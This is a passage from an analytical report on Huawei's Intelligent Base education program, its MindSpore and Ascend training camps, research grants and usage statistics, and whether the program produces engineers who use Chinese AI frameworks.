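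On the second day, the Fuzhou students worked on operators for realistic industrial uses. Su then showed them how to use CANN's open-source code, test an operator and contribute it to the project. The camp took place shortly before the contest, and 东南网 describes it as a last chance for contestants to fill gaps in their skills. Some contestants said it had solved engineering problems they ran into while preparing. The article appeared before the contest, so it does not show whether students who attended did better than those who didn't.

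Only the Ascend and HarmonyOS courses are compulsory, while the framework course is an elective. A student can therefore go from the compulsory programming course through the camp to the contest, and learn a good deal about Huawei's chips, without taking the course on Chinese frameworks. The article places the camp under the ICT Academy and does not mention Intelligent Base, so it is evidence of how Huawei's training can work as a whole, not of what the Ministry's program achieved.

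A longer and broader camp opened at Lanzhou University on July 28, 2026. More than 90 students signed up for four days on AI basics, Ascend processor design, operators and open-source large models, according to 中华网's *华为ICT学院昇腾开发者高校训练营暨CANN启航营在兰州大学开营* (2026). The camp included a small competition with awards for the best participants.

The Lanzhou program also included adapting PyTorch to Ascend. Wang Xin, a deputy head of Huawei's industry development department in China, told the students that the company wanted to train people for China's domestic AI ecosystem. Since the training included PyTorch, Huawei seems to care more about getting students to use its chips than about getting them to give up a foreign framework. This makes commercial sense because students who already know PyTorch have less to learn before they can use Ascend.

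### Paying for research in MindSpore

The main incentive for researchers is a fund that Huawei runs with the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), a national learned society. The fund gives scientists at universities and research institutes money, computing power and technical help. In return, they do their research in MindSpore and aim to publish it in leading journals and conferences. Huawei and CAAI say they want to promote MindSpore's use in research.

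The third round opened on September 6, 2022. MindSpore offered up to 30 grants of 90,000 yuan (about $13,000 at the time) and up to 10 of 180,000 yuan, for a maximum total of 4.5 million yuan (roughly $650,000). Researchers had to apply by October 10, and those who won grants had to finish their projects by October 30, 2023.

Such a grant could pay for a graduate student's work or for travel to conferences, but not for a large laboratory. Some researchers may value the free computing power as much as the cash. A team that already has its code in PyTorch has to weigh these benefits against the time needed to move the code to MindSpore, and to move it back if the next project has no such grant.

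By the close of the second round in April 2023, nearly 100 teams had produced more than 400 papers, or about four per team, according to MindSpore's *共筑AI创新之源* (2023). MindSpore said it had supported more than 600 papers in leading venues in total. If that total includes the fund's papers, the fund accounts for about two-thirds of it, and the rest came from researchers who used MindSpore without this grant, though they may have had other support from Huawei.

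The fund then became smaller and possibly more selective. The third round allowed at most 40 projects, and the 2023–24 round supported only 15. CAAI and Huawei, now joined by Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, also supported 7 projects through a separate fund for work on CANN, the software beneath the MindSpore framework. According to MindSpore (2023), 35 AI specialists first assessed the proposals and 12 made the final choice. The organizers said they wanted to encourage original research and the use of AI in science.

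### A logo on Papers with Code

In 2024 the MindSpore community also offered students a reward for making the framework more visible in research. Students had to port a published paper's code to MindSpore and get the MindSpore logo to appear on the paper's page on Papers with Code, a website that linked AI papers to their code and showed which framework the code used.

Porting a paper's code was useful practice because students had to understand the model, find the matching operators and check that the new version gave similar results. Other researchers could also use the finished code. But each new logo meant only that a student had ported the code, not necessarily that the original researchers had chosen MindSpore. Students could no longer earn rewards this way after Papers with Code closed in July 2025.

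## Whether the program produces engineers who use Chinese frameworks

Intelligent Base can produce engineers who use Chinese frameworks only if students learn Huawei's tools, some keep using them after they graduate, and employers adopt them. Employers find the tools cheaper to adopt when they can hire graduates who already know them, and the resulting jobs give later students a reason to learn them. PyTorch already benefits from a similar feedback loop, but MindSpore has to start one from a much smaller user base.

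Large enrolments don't guarantee that many students will go on to use MindSpore at work. Suppose 1,000 students take a course, 400 become competent and 40 of those use MindSpore in their jobs. Huawei could truthfully report 1,000 participants, but the program would have produced 40 engineers who use MindSpore.

### How many students take part

The clearest national figure for Intelligent Base is the 72 universities that the Ministry selected in 2020. Huawei's much larger totals for its education work cover the whole company and many countries. Huawei says that by the end of 2025 it had developed more than 3,000 courses, issued more than 1.1 million certificates and "cultivated" more than 18 million developers. It doesn't list Intelligent Base's courses, teachers or students separately.

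Huawei also counts 3.8 million Kunpeng developers, 4 million Ascend developers and 10 million registered HarmonyOS developers. These add up to 17.8 million, so the 18 million total appears to be a simple sum. If so, a student who tried both Kunpeng and Ascend counts twice. Huawei counts ICT Academy students separately, and its latest total is 1.8 million from more than 3,500 colleges and universities.

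In December 2025, Ji Weixing, a deputy dean at Beijing Normal University, described a training system for large AI models that the university had built with MindSpore. It had reached more than 100 universities and 400 teachers, or about four teachers per university, according to 环球网, a state-owned news site. The system includes camps and contests as well as courses, so some of these universities may not teach MindSpore for credit.

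Beihang University signed its Intelligent Base agreement in April 2021. According to MindSpore's report on a campus event, Luo Jing, Huawei's director of university and research talent development, said that about 5,600 students had taken courses under the agreement by September 2022. It is unclear whether this figure counts students once for each course they took, or how many of the courses used MindSpore.

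At the same event, two Beihang doctoral students, Li Lanhao and Ding Yifu, described research projects they had carried out in MindSpore. Their projects are better evidence of actual use than the 5,600 enrolments, though they come from only two students.

### What students learned

Beihang also tried out Ascend in teaching before Intelligent Base existed. From October 2019 to September 2020, Yang Jianlei led a project with Huawei that brought the chips into three courses, on intelligent computing systems, AI accelerators and the architecture of intelligent computers. Yang's team rewrote the syllabuses with materials from Huawei and designed practical exercises. When the pandemic moved teaching online, the team built a platform where students could submit programs written at home and run them remotely.

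The team then surveyed its students and used the answers to revise later rounds of the courses. 环球网 calls the project's results good but gives no survey figures and mentions no comparison group.

A survey can show where students got stuck or whether they enjoyed a course. To measure what Ascend itself added, the team would have needed a similar class doing equivalent exercises on other hardware, with both classes taking the same test before and after. If the Ascend class improved from 50 to 70 points and the other class from 50 to 69, nearly all of the gain would come from taking the course, not from using Ascend. Such a study was probably feasible, because Yang's platform collected data on how students used it.

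In *基于华为"智能基座"的数据库系统原理金课建设探索与实践* (2024), Zou Xianxia and Zhao Sen describe a database course they redesigned at Jinan University with Intelligent Base support. They combined online and classroom teaching, set practical work at several levels and involved Huawei. In the abstract, they say the design made the course more advanced, innovative and challenging, but they give no test results there and mention no comparison group. An Intelligent Base project at Jinan helped fund the work. A database course would in any case be weak evidence about AI frameworks.

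These projects show that teachers put real effort into redesigning courses, but not whether students learned more than they would have with other tools. Neither account covers the students' later jobs.

### Downloads, contributors and papers

MindSpore's own figures might show whether people use the framework outside class. *昇思MindSpore AI框架下载量超1300万* (崔, 2025) reports that it had more than 13 million downloads and more than 52,000 contributors by December 2025. 环球网 reports the same numbers, but both reports come from MindSpore's summit in Hangzhou, so neither confirms the other.

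Download counts usually include repeat installations. An automated test server that installs a fresh copy every night adds 365 downloads a year. A class of 60 students adds at least 60, even if none of them opens the software again after the exam.

The community's quarterly reports give more detail about its contributors. The table compares the totals MindSpore published for the end of March 2025 with those MindSpore (2026) reported a year later. An issue is a bug report, request or question, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code.

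| Running total | March 2025 | March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | over 45,000 | over 52,000 | about 16% |
| Issues | 41,400 | 89,700 | about 117% |
| Pull requests | 109,000 | 115,200 | about 6% |

The 2026 totals average about two pull requests per contributor. A few full-time engineers probably submitted a large share of them, so the typical contributor may have submitted one or none. In 2025 MindSpore called all 45,000 of its contributors "core" contributors, but they can't all be core in the ordinary sense of the word.

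The jump in issues, which averages about 12,000 a quarter, is also odd because MindSpore reported only 310 new issues for the first quarter of 2026. The 310 may cover only its active working groups, or MindSpore may have changed how it counts the total. Either way, the doubling in issues is poor evidence that the number of users doubled.

The figures for that quarter are more useful than the running totals. They describe a respectable software project, but a much smaller one than 52,000 contributors would suggest. The 78 members of six active working groups took part in 24 meetings, and the community accepted 1,102 pull requests and added more than 459,000 lines of code.

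The MindSpore project also pays for some of the activity it counts. In its 2025 "open-source internship", students could earn points for tasks done from their dormitories and were paid for the points the following month. The project rewarded developers for porting selected models to MindSpore. It ran a fund with the Chinese Physical Society and a quantum technology center to support papers that used open-source quantum software such as MindSpore Quantum. The CAAI research fund and the reward for logos on Papers with Code worked similarly.

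In Summer of Open Source, a program begun by a software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 103 students applied for paid MindSpore projects and 22 completed one over four months. One student moved a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from another framework to MindSpore, and another added a search method to software for running language models. These students almost certainly learned a lot, but their code would count in MindSpore's totals whether or not they ever used the framework again.

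The same caution applies to the nearly 2,500 academic papers that 环球网 credits to MindSpore, since grants paid for some of them. 环球网 also ranks MindSpore first in China and second in the world among AI frameworks, but doesn't explain the method. If the ranking depends on papers, the grants could have helped raise it.

A framework's share of papers, code repositories or job advertisements would be a better test, because a running total can grow even while the framework's share falls. CAICT's figure for PyTorch, almost 59% of papers that used a framework, dates from 2021, when the first Intelligent Base students had barely begun. A count of current job advertisements that list MindSpore, PyTorch or Ascend C would give a better idea of what graduates need to know. To isolate the program's effect, researchers would also have to compare graduates of the 72 universities with similar graduates of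 other universities.

### Employers and large models

Some large Chinese employers use MindSpore. At the December 2025 summit, Zhi Yuduo, a researcher at China Merchants Bank, said the bank had used it to train a language model with around 10 billion parameters. The bank uses its models for about a hundred tasks, including sorting customer complaints. COMAC, China's state-owned airliner maker, presented an AI agent it had built on MindSpore for designing wings.

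环球网 counts more than 3,100 industry applications, but many may require little knowledge of MindSpore. For instance, several companies in the community's 2025 report built products around existing language models such as DeepSeek. This requires far fewer framework specialists than training a new model.

None of these examples connects adoption to university teaching. *Huawei Connect 2025*, from the American research firm Forrester, attributes Huawei's push into AI infrastructure to US export controls, which block access to Nvidia's high-end chips. A bank that can't buy those chips may choose Ascend first and then look for people who can program it. In that case the loop would start with a chip shortage, and employers would create the demand for graduates.

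The strongest evidence that MindSpore can handle serious work is GLM-Image, an image generator from the Chinese AI company Zhipu. According to the MindSpore project, Zhipu trained the model entirely with MindSpore on Ascend chips, and it scored highest among open-source models on two tests of drawing legible text in images.

The evidence from other models is less clear. The community's 2026 report describes TeleChat3, a 105-billion-parameter language model from China Telecom, as fully homegrown, but the description doesn't name the framework used to train it. The MindSpore version of DeepSeek-V3 adapts a model that DeepSeek had already released so that developers can train or run it on Ascend. It is not evidence that DeepSeek itself chose MindSpore.

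### The turn to CANN and PyTorch

Huawei has become a substantial supporter of PyTorch. It belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, and several of its developers won the project's annual contributor awards in 2025. Its training camp in Lanzhou in 2026 taught PyTorch on Ascend, while the one in Fuzhou focused on CANN and operators.

MindSpore has also become easier to use alongside PyTorch. The two can now exchange data through DLPack, a common format for describing where an array of numbers sits in memory, so both can read the same array without copying it. Developers of SGLang, software for running large language models efficiently, have accepted code that wraps MindSpore models so that SGLang can run them with its existing components. An engineer can therefore use MindSpore for one part of a system and PyTorch for the rest.

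Huawei is also opening CANN's source code. When a slow or faulty operator sits below the framework, students can use the code to trace the problem, fix it and offer the fix to the project. The process may not have been complete at the end of 2025, because Huawei's review of the year describes CANN as already open source in one place and as "going fully" open source in another. Even with open code, students need an Ascend processor to run an operator written in Ascend C.

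Huawei is still investing in MindSpore, even though the certificates barely test it and the national contest lets teams work on Ascend without it. MindSpore 2.8 came out in January 2026 with a set of features called HyperParallel, for groups of servers connected closely enough to work as one computer. With one of these features, a programmer states how to divide the data and weights, and the framework works out how to distribute the calculation. That same month, Huawei's Ascend community released a MindSpore course on large models, with free online laboratories and a certificate.

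A better explanation, as the Lanzhou camp suggested, is that Huawei wants people to use Ascend with any framework. Huawei gives MindSpore away, so a PyTorch user on Ascend is worth about as much to its hardware business as a MindSpore user, and there are far more PyTorch users to win over. MindSpore remains useful where Huawei wants to design the framework and hardware together, as with its largest clusters. Huawei has not announced this strategy, which is inferred from what it teaches and builds.

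Some universities may not follow Huawei's approach. Beijing Institute of Technology, for example, is steering first-year students away from PyTorch. If Huawei's approach prevails, the program could produce many engineers who work mainly on improving operators for Ascend but write their models in PyTorch. They would use Chinese software in CANN, but not a Chinese framework.

### Immature tools

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, argued in April 2026 that Huawei's developer ecosystem is a more complex challenge than its hardware, and that gaps remain between its AI ecosystem and those of other platforms. An ecosystem matters to students mostly because it affects whether a published model runs without changes and whether someone has already solved the errors they encounter. Hao and Yang's remark about how hard beginners found the technology is consistent with this.

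MindSpore's reports contain evidence on both sides. Its developers adapted Protenix, an open-source reproduction of the protein model AlphaFold 3, to Ascend. At first it could train only on sequences of up to 64 units. They then used recomputation, which discards some intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. This saves memory but requires more computation. The limit rose to 768, and peak memory use fell from about 20 gigabytes to 7.

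So the tools can improve quickly, but someone had to do this work before the model was very useful. A student with a deadline might reasonably choose PyTorch on an Nvidia chip. Performance claims also call for caution. At the December summit, Jin Xuefeng, who chairs MindSpore's technical committee, presented a feature that moves data out of the chip's scarce memory, and said it speeds up training by more than 20%. The community's report the following April put the average gain at just over 10%.

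The number of issues can't establish how satisfied developers are, because a popular, well-maintained framework may attract more bug reports than a bad one that few people use. Better measures would be how long serious bugs stay open and how often common PyTorch models fail on Ascend.

### Courses shaped by one company

A company that supplies the equipment, trains the teachers and helps write the textbooks has a lot of influence over what students learn. According to 环球网, the results of Yang's project at Beihang included helping Huawei build a complete Ascend computing ecosystem. This benefits Huawei commercially, though it may be compatible with good teaching. A department that depends on donated equipment may also find it awkward to decide that another company's tools would be better.

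Wang and colleagues, who run such courses at Central China Normal University, defend the partnership as innovative and productive. They know the teaching well, but they also manage the partnership and were writing in Huawei's magazine. The list from Beijing Institute of Technology offers some independent reassurance because it names the university's own staff as the teachers. Huawei's influence is probably greatest in short practical courses that its own engineers teach.

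Students also risk learning skills that only Huawei's customers need, but some skills transfer better than others. Someone who learns to divide data into blocks and overlap copying with calculation can apply the idea to Nvidia's chips, though the code would need rewriting. Knowledge of Ascend C's particular commands is less portable. A course that makes students write the same operator for two kinds of chip would show them which parts of their knowledge are specific to Huawei.

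Export controls are the best reason to accept some of that risk. If Chinese employers can't count on buying Nvidia's best chips, engineers who can program Ascend may be in demand even if the tools are worse. Graduates who move abroad, or whose employers have plenty of Nvidia chips, would benefit less from knowing Ascend.

The other main argument is cost. Huawei's *Accelerate Kunpeng Ascend native innovation* (2024) sets out a plan to spend 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) a year for three years on developers and software for the company's processors. It also promises to donate 100,000 small development boards to developers at universities and elsewhere for teaching, contests and research. The spending covers companies as well as universities, and the announcement does not show how many boards were delivered. Still, a board that students can take home is an advantage for a department with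 few AI chips. The department also needs exercises that run on the board, which Huawei already has.
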